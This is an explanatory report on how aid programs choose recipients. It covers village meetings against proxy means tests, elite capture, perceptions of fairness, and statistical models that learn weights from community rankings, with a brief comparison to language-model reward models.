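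Chiefs favored their relatives, who made up 27 percent of the sample. Compared with similar households, relatives were 6 percentage points more likely to get farm supplies and 12 points more likely to get food. But the relatives were no richer than other villagers, and they spent slightly less on purchased food, so favoring them sent little aid to people who did not need it. The sample excluded people with bank accounts, about 15 percent of households, so favors to a chief's most prosperous relatives would not appear in the data.

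The chiefs made more mistakes than a simulated proxy means test would have, judging by households' recent food spending. They were wrong about farm supplies about as often as a random draw would have been. Some of those apparent mistakes may have been deliberate, because fertilizer does little good for the poorest household if nobody there can farm intensively.

To test this, Basurto and colleagues compared the food and fertilizer programs. Suppose a chief ranks households by $w_i g_i$, where $w_i$ is how much the chief values helping household $i$ and $g_i$ is how much the household would gain. If a sack of maize helps every poor household about equally, the food list mostly reflects $w_i$, including any favoritism. Differences between the fertilizer list and the food list should then reflect who would produce more with fertilizer.

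Chiefs gave relatively more farm supplies to households with more to gain from fertilizer, which the formula would not have done. They did this mainly in villages where households shared a lot, so a good harvest on one farm could feed people on others. In such places, a list that looks poorly targeted might reduce hunger more than an accurate one.

None of this was randomized, and the gains were measured by asking farmers in 2014, after years of subsidies, to estimate their own returns to fertilizer. Those who had received more fertilizer may have learned to use it better. If so, their higher returns would be partly a result of the chiefs' choices rather than a reason for them.

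### Why leaders took more in some places

The estimates differ in who might have gained and in how strong the evidence is.

| Program | Possible gainers and comparison | Advantage | Control of the list randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, $3 payment | Leaders and relatives, closed compared with open meetings | +4 points, not significant | Yes |
| Indonesia, six-year cash transfer | Formal leaders and relatives, closed compared with open meetings | −4 points, not significant | Yes |
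| Indonesia, existing programs | Formal leaders and relatives, compared with others at equal consumption | +3 to +8 points | No |
| Niger, averaged ranking | Committee members, compared with similar households | +8 points, weak evidence | No |
| Malawi, farm supplies and food | Chiefs' relatives, compared with similar households | +6 and +12 points | No |

The size of the benefit can't explain the whole difference between Indonesia and Niger. Niger's transfer was worth roughly 14 percent of what a typical recipient family of seven consumed in a year. Indonesia's conditional transfer was worth 5 to 19 percent of a very poor household's consumption, and leaders there did not take more than their share.

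Open meetings don't explain the difference between Niger and Indonesia either. Putting one's own name forward is presumably harder in a public meeting than in one of Niger's five-person committees, but Indonesia's closed meetings were almost as small, and leaders there still gained no advantage.

The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different people. In Niger they looked at the people doing the ranking, while in Indonesia they looked at all leaders and their relatives, most of whom were not at the meetings. If the invited leaders helped only their own households, the effect would look smaller in this larger group. Alatas and colleagues got similar results when they counted only leaders' own households, but some of those leaders would not have been at the meetings either.

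The evidence best fits the idea that leaders take more when their claim to be poor is believable. Only about 12 percent of the surveyed households received Indonesia's conditional transfer, and a village secretary can't easily pose as one of the very poorest. Health insurance reached 42 percent of households and Niger's program 43 percent, and leaders' estimated advantage was about 8 points in both. Niger's villages were also so uniformly poor that hardly anyone could say a committee member didn't deserve a place. Within Indonesia, capture appeared to be greater in villages that had received more places than their number of poor households warranted. But these programs differ in many other ways, and none of the experiments varied how many people the program covered.

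### What a model would learn from a captured list

A model copies favoritism only where its inputs reveal who had influence, so it might learn little favoritism from Niger's committees. Suppose that families living near the center of a village are 10 percentage points more likely than others to have someone on a committee, and that the model's inputs include where each family lives but not committee membership. An 8.2-point advantage for members would then give central families an undeserved boost of only about 0.8 points.

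Family ties are easier for a model to learn. If surnames or a registry of relatives identified a Malawian chief's kin, a model trained on the food aid lists could reproduce nearly all of their 12-point advantage. It could keep giving them that advantage after the chief died and another branch of the family took over.

Payment records are convenient training labels because every program keeps them, but they can differ from both the original selection and the final distribution of aid. In Indonesia's existing programs, formal leaders had an advantage in receiving benefits but not in the official targeting data, so a model trained on payment records could learn a bias that the original selection did not have. In Malawi, 77 percent of households that received a farm voucher shared it, usually on the chief's instructions, so a model trained on the voucher list would have no data on who else benefited.

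## Which method do people regard as fair?

In 2005 Indonesia's government launched a national cash transfer that paid 19.2 million households about $10 a month, and it renewed the program in 2008. Statistics officers met with neighborhood leaders to list possible recipients, then ran a proxy means test on those households. Many people thought the results were wrong and protested. According to Alatas and colleagues, some village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the program. The researchers and the government designed the experiment with the $3 payment partly to learn which method people would accept.

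Someone who calls an aid program fair may approve of the procedure, agree with the names on the list, or be glad to have received the money. A widow who gets nothing may think a village meeting is the right way to decide but that her neighbors decided wrongly, while a shopkeeper paid by mistake may be happy with the procedure, the list and the money. If the only survey question is whether people are "satisfied with the targeting", the answers mix all three attitudes. The studies in Indonesia and Niger also included narrower questions, so their results can partly separate the three.

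### Complaints and approval in Indonesia

After the selection, program staff posted two copies of each list in visible places such as food stalls and mosques. They left a suggestion box next to the list, with a stack of anonymous cards on which people could say whether the list had missed any poor households or included any that were not poor. Staff collected the box after at least three days. Facilitators also interviewed the neighborhood heads, and in Central Java a survey firm interviewed three households in each neighborhood.

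The table shows the averages for the proxy villages and, for each of the other methods, those averages plus the method's estimated effect. Results in parentheses do not differ significantly from the proxy's.

| | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints made to the head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
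| Households' rating of the method (1 to 4) | 3.2 | 3.4 | (3.3) |
| Households' overall satisfaction (1 to 4) | 3.0 | 3.3 | (3.1) |
| Poor households that respondents would add | 1.5 | 0.9 | (1.5) |
| Households that respondents would remove | 1.0 | 0.4 | (0.8) |

People in the community villages left about 1.1 fewer complaints in the box than people in the proxy villages. They used the box almost as much, leaving about 10 comments per neighborhood compared with 11, so a general lack of interest does not explain the difference in complaints.

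Paying out the money also went more smoothly where the community had chosen the recipients. Facilitators had difficulty distributing it in about 7 percent of those neighborhoods, compared with 13.5 percent of the neighborhoods that used proxy scores. Neighborhood heads who expected trouble could ask for door-to-door payment instead of a public meeting, and fewer did so where the community had chosen. These differences are useful evidence because they do not depend on what people told an interviewer.

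The heads' approval of the method rose by 38 percentage points, but households' own rating rose by only 0.16 on a four-point scale, so the heads' approval is a weaker guide to what villagers thought. Heads have to face the families that get no aid, and a public ranking lets them say that the neighborhood decided.

Sumarto and colleagues found a similar increase in approval when villages chose recipients for the cash transfer worth almost $1,000, which gave people more reason to complain than $3 did. Households and village heads were both more satisfied than in proxy villages, and households' ratings were again about a quarter of a point higher. This time, however, households that saw the list of recipients did not want significantly fewer changes to it. They preferred the procedure but did not clearly agree more with its results. The communities had started from names that the formula supplied,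 so the two kinds of list may have been too similar for opinions of them to differ much.

### Taking part and having the final say

In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction between open community meetings and closed ones where only a few leaders met, although attendance was much lower at the closed meetings. Most of the people who approved of the closed meetings had not been there, which suggests that taking part is not why people approve of community selection.

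That leaves two likely explanations. Villagers may have preferred the list itself, or liked knowing that local people had made it. To test this, the researchers calculated an approximate proxy score for each household and checked how closely each neighborhood's final list followed those scores. If people liked community selection because its lists differed from the formula's, the gain in satisfaction should have been smaller where the two largely agreed, but it was about the same. Alatas and colleagues therefore lean toward the local process, though they add that the list may matter too, since villagers wanted to change fewer names.

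The hybrid results complicate that explanation. Every hybrid neighborhood held a ranking meeting, and the final lists matched neighbors' private opinions better than the proxy's lists did. Yet households were no more satisfied than under the proxy means test and wanted about as many changes to the lists. The main difference from the community method was that a proxy check followed the meeting, and the facilitator announced this at the start. Villagers may care more about whether the government will overrule them than about being consulted.

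The experiment did not separately vary who had the final say, so this is only a plausible reading. The household survey also covered just one of the three provinces. The complaints and the heads' answers came from all three, and by those measures the hybrid did better than the proxy means test but worse than the community ranking.

Whether people accept a model trained on community rankings depends as much on why they approved of the community's decisions as on how much they approved. Suppose the model reproduced a meeting's list exactly. Villagers who had approved of the names should accept the model's list too, but those who had approved because their neighbors made the decision might support it no more than the proxy formula's list. None of the Indonesian experiments tested this, but the hybrid results suggest that people who approve of a meeting will not necessarily approve of a process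 in which a formula decides.

### Suspicion of committees in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer surveyed households in 162 villages three to five months after payments began, aiming to interview four recipient households and four others in each village. Across all methods, 49 percent of respondents were "very satisfied" with the way the program chose recipients, 40 percent were "satisfied" and 2 percent were "unsatisfied." Average satisfaction was about 3.3 on a four-point scale for the committees, the proxy means test and the food formula alike.

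Receiving the money made a much larger difference. Satisfaction averaged 3.7 among recipients and 2.9 among non-recipients, and 94 percent of recipients wanted future programs to use the same method, compared with 71 percent of non-recipients. These gaps probably reflect some gratitude or disappointment, but a poor family that gets nothing also has direct evidence of at least one mistake.

A program can therefore raise its average satisfaction by covering more people, with no improvement in how it selects them. If a share $r$ of households receives aid, average satisfaction is

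$$\bar S = r\,S_R + (1-r)\,S_N,$$

where $S_R$ is the average among recipients and $S_N$ the average among everyone else. With Niger's figures, a program that covers 20 percent of households would score 3.06 and one that covers 70 percent would score 3.46, assuming that each group's average stays the same. The difference of 0.4 is larger than the gain from community selection in Indonesia. Comparing methods within each experiment avoids most of this problem, because the researchers set the villages' quotas in the same way under every method.

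Non-recipients' opinions are a harder test for a method, because they received no transfer that could have won their approval. In villages where committees had chosen recipients, 65 percent of non-recipients wanted to use the same method again, compared with about 72 percent for the proxy means test and 76 percent for the food formula. The evidence of a difference from committees is clear for the food formula and weaker for the proxy means test. Premand and Schnitzer conclude in the abstract of their 2021 article that non-recipients find formulas more legitimate than committees. That conclusion rests mainly on willingness to repeat the method, since non-recipients' satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods.

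Non-recipients were more willing to repeat the proxy means test, even though they were more likely to see mistakes in its list. About 42 percent of those in proxy villages said that the program had included at least one household that was not poor, compared with 30 percent in committee villages. By measured consumption, however, the proxy's recipients were poorer than the committees'.

Distrust of the committees may explain this. In Premand and Schnitzer's survey, 48 percent of respondents thought that committee members might try to benefit themselves, and most of those people believed it very strongly. Those who thought so were also more likely to oppose using committees again. The suspicion had some basis, since members' households did have an advantage in the rankings. Committee members also have relatives in the village whom they could favor, so people may put a committee's mistakes down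 to favoritism and a formula's down to bad luck.

The 2018 working paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for perceived mistakes. According to its text, 36 percent of respondents said that the program had included someone who was not poor, and 56 percent said that it had left out someone who was. The averages in its table imply about 30 and 81 percent. In both sets, more people reported wrongful exclusion than wrongful inclusion, as one would expect from a program too small to cover all the poor.

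As with favoritism, differences in group size and transfer value can't fully explain why Niger's committees were less popular than Indonesia's meetings. Premand and Schnitzer point to the favoritism and gaps in knowledge they found in Niger, and add that trust, inequality and the way officials explain a method may also matter. Agreement with the list probably mattered too. Unlike Indonesia's meetings, Niger's committees matched villagers' views no better than the formula did, so people had less reason to accept committees they did not trust.

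### Public disputes over who gets aid

People who think an aid list is wrong may do more than complain. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, studied an Indonesian cash transfer program that combined community input with a proxy means test. They found that mistakes in choosing recipients damaged relations within communities. Crime became more common, and people took less part in community life.

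These findings concern the harm done by mistakes and do not show that combining the two methods caused it. The mistakes were not randomly assigned, so communities where officials made many of them may have had other problems that also affected crime. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer asked recipients how often there was tension or conflict between villagers, and found no significant difference between selection methods in how the answers changed after payments began.

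Arguments over Indonesia's lists have continued. In September 2025, Indonesian media reported that 45 percent of people receiving social assistance might be the wrong recipients, as McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Who gets help and why?* Other reports claimed that more than 1.9 million households had received benefits for which they did not qualify. The government promised to digitize the system and strengthen oversight. Officials began checking 12 million recipients, and they removed 1.9 million from the conditional cash transfer, the same program that Sumarto and colleagues had studied. Local media also described poor families going without, jealousy between neighbors and protests over unfair distribution, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why?*

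A proxy means test can produce a figure close to the media reports' 45 percent without corruption or incompetence. In the experiment with the $3 payment, the error rates imply that about 41 percent of the formula's recipients were not poor, even though enumerators had just visited every household. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money in Indonesia's 2005–06 transfer went to households that were not poor. These figures may not use the same definition as the media reports, and the programs covered different shares of the population. Still, although the government's plan can fix outdated records and catch some false answers, it can't remove the errors that arise because households with the same visible traits have different living standards.

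In Jordan, the dispute is about ranking itself as well as bad data. The country's Takaful program, which began in 2019 with World Bank support, pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024). The program screens out families that do not meet basic criteria, then uses an algorithm to rank the rest by economic vulnerability. Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants, recipients, officials and activists and concluded that the algorithm uses unreliable data about people's finances. It also argued that reducing complicated lives to a crude ranking sets households against one another and makes people feel unfairly treated.

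The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the "most redistributive and cost-effective" antipoverty programs active in Jordan. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Jordan HRW report claims flawed algorithms exclude people from cash support*, the Bank also said that technology is no substitute for contact between institutions and people, and that it was working with Jordan's National Aid Fund, which runs the program, to refine the algorithm.

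Both sides could be right, because a program can send more of its money to poor people than other programs do and still misjudge many families. The Bank's comparison covers the program as a whole, so it does not resolve the complaint of a family that the algorithm has misjudged. The interviews show that people have such complaints, but they can't show how common the mistakes are or whether another ranking method would make fewer.

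Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace this kind of targeting with universal social protection, which would give everyone income support at key moments in their lives. Its objection to setting households against one another would also apply to community ranking. At village meetings in Indonesia, people compare families in front of their neighbors, yet many villagers preferred this to a formula.

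### Perceived and actual fairness

Surveys and complaint boxes measure perceived fairness. Actual fairness depends on whether a program treats people in similar need alike, by a standard it can defend, and whether someone it has misjudged can get the mistake corrected. Perceived fairness matters in practice because a program can't run well if officials resign and recipients are afraid to collect their money in public, but it is less reliable as evidence that the program chose the right people.

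The Indonesian complaint box shows why. The number of complaints can be written as

$$K = E \times d \times s,$$

where $E$ is the number of errors, $d$ is the chance that someone notices an error and regards it as one, and $s$ is the chance that this person then complains. Measured by consumption, the community method made about 10 percent more errors than the proxy means test, yet it drew 64 percent fewer complaints. Each error therefore led to only about a third as many complaints. Villagers may have had a different idea of who is poor, failed to notice the errors, or noticed them and said nothing.

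Silence is unlikely to be the main reason, because villagers also wanted fewer changes when interviewers asked them at home. The private rankings suggest that a different idea of poverty explains part of the result. But villagers can't report mistakes they don't know about. Neighbors who leave the sick van driver's family off the list because of its house will later tell an interviewer that the list is right. Asking villagers to judge a list that villagers made therefore favors the community method, much as the consumption benchmark favors the formula.

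Public approval can be a poor measure of whether people think a selection is fair. In Niger, an aid program presented every list of selected households to the village for correction before paying anyone. Villagers confirmed more than 99 percent of the households under each of the three selection methods. But in private interviews months later, about a third of respondents said that the program had included someone who was not poor. According to Premand and Schnitzer, reports from the field suggested that people avoided objecting to a list in public.

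Approval matters more on questions of values than on questions of fact. How much widowhood should count compared with low consumption is partly a question of values, so if the people affected accept their community's answer, the government has a reason to accept it too, even when it departs from the official measure of poverty. But neighbors' satisfaction with the list doesn't establish whether a particular father has stopped earning.

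A majority's approval also can't justify a list that treats a minority badly. Indonesia's rice program, for example, put religious minorities at a clear disadvantage, which a satisfaction survey could easily have missed. If 5 percent of a village's households belong to such a minority, a survey of three randomly chosen households has about a 14 percent chance of including any of them. Pooling hundreds of villages would include more of them, but they would still make up about 5 percent of the sample, so their dissatisfaction would barely show unless researchers reported it separately.

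## How can a model be trained to reproduce community rankings?

A village meeting produces a list for one village, while officials can apply the formula from a proxy means test anywhere. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (Follett and Henderson, 2023) combines the two. Its model adds up weighted traits, as a proxy means test does, but uses the weights that best reproduce how villagers ranked their neighbors at community meetings. The figures below come from the article's 2022 preprint.

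Follett and Henderson call this a hybrid method. It requires meetings in only a sample of villages, whereas in the Indonesian experiment's hybrid, every village held a meeting and a formula then chose from the shortlist. Enumerators record the usual traits of households in the sampled villages, and the model learns how those traits relate to the rankings. In the other villages, officials need only the questionnaire. The program avoids the long consumption survey, but it still has to visit every household it wants to score.

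### From an ordering to a set of weights

The regression behind a proxy means test needs a number for each household, and a string of cards supplies only an order. Using the positions themselves, from 1 to 54, would treat every gap between neighboring cards as equal. Follett and Henderson instead assume that villagers place each household by a hidden score:

$$z_i = x_i\delta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,1)$$

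Here $x_i$ is the list of household $i$'s traits, and $\delta$ holds the weights that villagers implicitly give them. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affected the household's rank, including villagers' private knowledge and carelessness. A higher score means that villagers see the household as better off, and the observed ranking orders households by score.

Villagers rank household $i$ as poorer than household $j$ when $z_i < z_j$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j < (x_j - x_i)\delta$. The two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance is therefore

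$$\Pr(i \text{ ranked poorer than } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(x_j - x_i)\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose that a brick house adds 0.6 to the score and a cow adds 0.4. A family with neither is one point below a family with both, and villagers would rank it as poorer with a probability of $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 76 percent. A gap of two points raises the chance to 92 percent, and with no gap it is 50 percent.

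Fixing the noise variance at 1 is a convention. Doubling all the weights and all the noise would leave every ranking unchanged, so rankings don't determine the score's unit. A score learned from rankings therefore can't be read as an amount of money, unlike a proxy score, which estimates consumption in rupiah.

The chance of a whole ranking has no simple formula, because all 54 scores have to fall in the right order at once. Follett and Henderson get around this with Gibbs sampling, a Bayesian technique that alternates between guessing the hidden scores and guessing the weights. If the weights have a normal prior centered on zero with variance matrix $V$, each round has two steps:

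$$z_i \mid \delta \sim N(x_i\delta,\, 1) \quad \text{restricted to} \quad z_{i-1} < z_i < z_{i+1}$$

$$\delta \mid z \sim N(AX^{\top}z,\; A), \qquad A = (X^{\top}X + V^{-1})^{-1}$$

In the first line, the subscripts follow the villagers' order from poorest to richest. If three households currently have scores of −0.8, 0.1 and 1.2, the sampler redraws the middle score near that household's weighted sum, but only between −0.8 and 1.2, so the order stays the same. The second line is an ordinary regression of the scores on the table of traits $X$, with the new weights drawn at random from the range that the regression supports. The new weights change the weighted sums, so the sampler repeats both steps for thousands of rounds. The average of the drawn weights becomes the formula, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

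The hidden-score model gives each household a single noise term per ranking, so it counts a mistake about a household only once, even though the mistake affects many pairwise comparisons. For example, a ranking of 54 households contains 1,431 pairs. If villagers wrongly believe that a son in the city sends money to his parents, that mistake can affect up to 53 pairs. A model trained on the pairs as if they were independent would greatly understate the uncertainty in its weights.

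### The link to reward models

Developers of language models use a close relative of this method. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred one usually scores higher, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that option $i$ beats option $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

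$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The formula for a reward model differs from the one for households only in the assumed shape of the noise. A gap of 1 between two scores gives a probability of 73 percent instead of 76. A reward model usually calculates its scores with a neural network, which could also be used to score households. The network might learn, for example, that owning a cow matters more in the countryside than in town. But it would need more rankings, and officials could no longer see directly how much each trait counts.

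The two kinds of model also share a weakness. If people's judgments depend on something the model can't observe, the learned scores amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the number of others it beats and averages the points over all voters. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which models how people allocate humanitarian aid, makes this point by applying a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

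Suppose 60 percent of villages rank a widow as the neediest of three households, followed by a sick van driver's family and then a landless laborer. The other 40 percent rank the driver's family first, the laborer second and the widow last. Each village gives a household one point for every household it ranks as less needy.

| | Points in 60% of villages | Points in 40% of villages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
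| Widow | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Driver's family | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Laborer | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A model trained on all the villages together would put the driver's family first, although most villages would help the widow first. If the laborer were missing from the training data, the widow would beat the driver's family by 0.6 to 0.4. The choice between two households can therefore depend on which other households the villagers ranked.

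AllotNet is meant to avoid this averaging by learning eight sets of weights instead of one. A separate component, called a gate, uses information about each participant to set how much each set counts. Nowak tested the model on 5.6 million simulated sessions with known preferences. It ranked the criteria in exactly the right order of importance and sorted the participants into their moral types fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet trained the model on real judgments, and because Nowak wrote the rules that the simulated participants followed, the test shows only that the model can find groups that exist in its data.

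Real data will also be scarce. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that neural choice models need at least 50 observations per weight. The most flexible part of AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000 choices, but the planned study will collect only several thousand comparisons for each subgroup. Similarly, if a program working with village rankings used separate weights for each region, it would respect local differences, but each set of weights would be based on fewer meetings.

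### Results in Burkina Faso and Indonesia

Follett and Henderson tested their method on data from two countries and compared its error rates with those of a proxy means test. Each model was trained to predict its own target.

| | Community-trained model, predicting community choices | Proxy means test, predicting consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 41% wrong | 57% wrong |
| Indonesia | 26% wrong | 30% wrong |

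In Indonesia, about 900 ranked households were enough to train the model. With nine households per neighborhood, as in Alatas and colleagues' survey, a government would need about 100 meetings. At that experiment's prices, the meetings and questionnaires would cost roughly $9,000, which is very little for a national program. A country with more varied living conditions than the sample would need more ranked households.

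The method works only if the recorded traits can predict how villagers rank households, which may not be true everywhere. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues did not train a model on the community rankings, but they checked how 21 characteristics of households and neighborhoods related to the community's choices. Only two, widowhood and the household's own view of its wealth, had a statistically clear link to those choices, compared with twelve for the proxy's choices. The check left out roofs and most possessions, so a full questionnaire might have predicted the rankings better. Still, a model trained on those rankings might have learned little beyond a preference for widows.

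### How the learned weights differ from a proxy's

Follett and Henderson also compare their learned weights on traits such as roofs, education and livestock with those of a proxy means test. The comparison is informative because each set of weights determines how much one trait counts relative to another. If a cow adds 0.4 to the score and a good roof adds 0.2, the model ranks a family with a cow and a poor roof as better off than one with a good roof and no cow.

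The Indonesian experiment suggests where weights learned from community rankings are likely to differ from those in a proxy formula. Alatas and colleagues ran a regression of neighbors' private rankings, holding consumption and the other proxy traits constant. Owning a cow or buffalo raised a household by 6.5 places out of 100, while a concrete or corrugated roof raised it by only about 3 and chickens made no difference. Having a household head who had finished senior high school added about 4 places. In the proxy formulas, the weight on the roof was positive in some districts and negative in others.

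The proxy and community lists differ more on schooling, which counted for much more in the proxy lists. A model trained on the community lists should therefore give schooling less weight than a proxy means test does. This would raise the chance of aid for a family with an educated head but little income, and lower it for a family whose head is uneducated but prosperous.

Weights learned from rankings can go out of date, as a proxy's can. Follett and Henderson describe a Bayesian model that can update them as new rankings arrive, using the estimates from one round as the prior for the next. Suppose past meetings put the weight on a television at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a few new meetings alone would put it at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The old estimate has a quarter of the variance, so it counts four times as much, and the updated weight is 0.46. This keeps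 a few odd meetings from changing the formula much, but it also slows the update if televisions really have become common among the poor.

### Why a more predictable target is not a better one

The lower error rates in Burkina Faso and Indonesia show that traits predicted community choices better than they predicted consumption. They do not show that the community-trained model finds more people in need, because an allocation can be easy to predict without reaching those people. If a program gave aid in alphabetical order, for example, a model given everyone's name would predict its choices without error.

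Some of the proxy's 57 percent error in Burkina Faso probably comes from errors in the consumption survey, which no formula could predict. Community rankings are probably easier to predict because neighbors judge by many of the things that enumerators record. The rice farmers in Java, for example, ranked each other almost entirely by assets. If villagers looked only at houses and land, a questionnaire about both could reproduce their list almost perfectly, and the meeting would add no new information.

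Anything villagers know beyond the recorded traits ends up in the noise term and isn't used to score new households. The sick van driver's family and its healthy neighbor have the same answers on the questionnaire, so the community-trained model gives them the same score, as the proxy means test did. It would do so even if villagers at a meeting knew about the illness and ranked the family much lower. The model can apply villagers' priorities in new places, but not their knowledge of particular families. Follett and Henderson propose an extension that adds further information about potential beneficiaries, which could distinguish the two families if the program collected it.

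The same problem arises with maps. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests models that use phone and satellite data to predict an index of asset deprivation. In the best-performing comparison, the model found 83 percent of the most deprived quarter of places. But the index itself picked out only 17 of the 25 administrative areas that a poverty headcount selected. The two figures concern different units and cutoffs, so they can't be multiplied to get the model's accuracy at finding consumption poverty. They still show that a model can reproduce its label well while the label misses many of the places that a program is meant to reach.

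A fairer comparison would score both models against both targets, and then against an outcome that neither was trained on, such as whether a family goes hungry in the following months. If the community-trained model were better at identifying those families, that would be evidence for using community choices as the training target, whereas its error rate on those choices is only evidence that the training worked.

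### Weighting several rankers

Some programs collect more than one ranking of the same households, as Niger did with its three committees. A simple average counts every ranker equally, whereas Follett and Henderson's model estimates how reliable each one is. Ranker $r$ sees the same weighted traits as the others but adds noise of a different size:

$$z_i^{(r)} = x_i\delta + \varepsilon_i^{(r)}, \qquad \varepsilon_i^{(r)} \sim N\!\left(0,\, \frac{1}{\omega_r}\right)$$

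The number $\omega_r$ is the ranker's precision. When two households are one point apart, a ranker with a precision of 1 puts them in the expected order 76 percent of the time. A precision of 4 raises this to 92 percent, and a precision of 0.25 lowers it to 64 percent. The sampler estimates the precisions along with the weights. If a ranker's order keeps departing from what the traits predict, the model lowers that ranker's precision, which gives the ranking less influence. With three rankers whose precisions are 4, 1 and 1, the first supplies two-thirds of the information about the weights.

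Giving less weight to less precise rankers can help when an informant was careless or barely knew the village. But precision measures agreement with the formula, and a ranker can have good reasons to depart from it. A health worker might know which families have someone seriously ill and rank them as poorer. If the questionnaire doesn't ask about illness, the model treats those placements as noise and gives less weight to the health worker's rankings. It would rate two leaders who judged everyone by their roofs as highly reliable.

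Researchers can also judge rankers by comparing their rankings with survey data on consumption and assets. *Perceived Need and Measured Well-Being* (Ranucci, Abay and Tiberti, 2025) did this in Ethiopia for households' rankings of themselves, their neighbors' rankings and community leaders' rankings. Households ranked about 20 families in their village, including their own, and six community leaders ranked the same families. All three kinds of ranking matched the survey data only weakly. The leaders' rankings came slightly closer than the neighbors', and both came closer than the households' rankings of themselves. An index combining all three did better than any one of them, so each probably contained some information that the others lacked.

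These results are also a reason not to give each kind of ranker a fixed weight across a whole country, because the rankings were more accurate in places hit by conflict or drought and quite inaccurate in herding communities. Accurate rankings could still be biased, since Ranucci and colleagues found signs of favoritism in both the neighbors' and the leaders' rankings. Weighting rankers by how closely they match consumption would also pull the combined ranking back toward consumption, which a proxy means test already predicts.

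### Removing the influence of local elites

A model trained on community rankings can learn favoritism along with need. Follett and Henderson's correction adds a variable for ties to local leaders:

$$z_i = x_i\delta + \gamma E_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if the household has such ties and 0 otherwise. During training, the model estimates $\gamma$, the difference that connections make to a household's rank when its other traits are the same. When the model scores households for a real program, officials set $\gamma$ to zero, so two households that differ only in their connections get the same score.

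Leaving connections out of the data could make matters worse. Suppose that leaders' relatives tend to live in brick houses and that meetings rank these relatives as poorer than they are. A model trained without data on connections would partly attribute the favorable ranks to the houses and learn that brick is a weaker sign of wealth than it really is. It would then favor households in brick houses everywhere, including in villages where no leader had interfered. Including $E_i$ in training lets the model separate the effect of connections from that of housing, provided that the data record connections accurately. If the variable covered only relatives, favoritism toward a leader's friends would still affect the model.

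In Indonesia, the estimate of $\gamma$ was −0.04, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.34. Taken at face value, villagers would rank a connected household as poorer than an otherwise identical unconnected one about 51 percent of the time, so connections would hardly matter. The interval runs from about 40 percent, a noticeable penalty for connected households, to 63 percent, a noticeable favor. Alatas and colleagues had found the opposite sign, with community lists ranking connected households as slightly better off than others with the same consumption. But their analysis held consumption constant, whereas this model holds visible traits constant, and the interval is wide enough to fit either result. Setting such an uncertain coefficient to zero changes little on average and may not remove any capture from the model.

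A deeper objection is that connections can be a real form of insurance, as Alatas and colleagues suggested. If villagers rank a widow whose brother runs the village as better off than the widow next door, they may be using relevant information. The coefficient combines this effect with any favoritism:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{insurance}} + \gamma_{\text{favoritism}}$$

The insurance part is positive because insurance makes a household better off, and the favoritism part is negative because favoritism makes a household look poorer. An estimate of −0.04 could mean that both parts are near zero, or that insurance adds 0.30 and favoritism subtracts 0.34. Setting the estimate to zero removes both parts, so if they are large, the model would lose information about need.

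The evidence for the insurance explanation is mixed. In the private rankings, people with family ties in the village ranked about 4 places poorer than others with the same consumption, while those with ties to leaders ranked 9 places richer. This counts against the idea, which Alatas and colleagues considered, that villagers expect relatives of any kind to take care of a household. Leaders' families may be better able to help relatives in a crisis than other families are. But ties to leaders may also be a sign of long-term wealth, which would again be information worth keeping.

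To remove only the favoritism, a program would need to know how much connections protect people. It could ask households whether someone lent them money or food after their last setback and include the answers in the model as a separate trait. The remaining effect of connections would then be a better measure of favoritism, although households might soon learn to say that nobody had helped them.

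### Comparing households in different villages

Every meeting ranks households within one village, so the rankings contain no evidence about which village is poorer. In the model, one can give each village $v$ its own general level of prosperity, $a_v$:

$$z_{iv} = a_v + x_{iv}\delta + \varepsilon_{iv}$$

In a comparison of two households from the same village, $a_v$ appears in both scores and cancels out. Villagers would produce the same ranking if everyone in the village were twice as rich. Anything else that all households in a village share, such as the distance to a paved road, also cancels out, so the model can't learn a weight for it.

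Officials can still use the learned weights to score households from different villages, but this assumes that every village has the same $a_v$. Suppose two families have the same roof and one cow each, but one lives near a town with high wages and the other a day's walk from any market. The formula gives them the same score. A proxy means test could score them differently, because its label is consumption and the survey would show that people near towns consume more.

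In Indonesia, using absolute scores to reallocate aid places between neighborhoods would have roughly doubled the proxy's lead, to 6 percentage points. A model trained on community rankings would have no sound basis for reallocating them.

People can also compare whole places, if they know more than one. Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020, *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*) recruited 224 residents of Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, including students and people reached through a taxi drivers' association. Each participant marked the parts of the city they knew. A computer then showed them pairs of the city's 452 subwards, its smallest administrative areas, and asked which was more affluent. The participants made 75,078 comparisons over two weeks.

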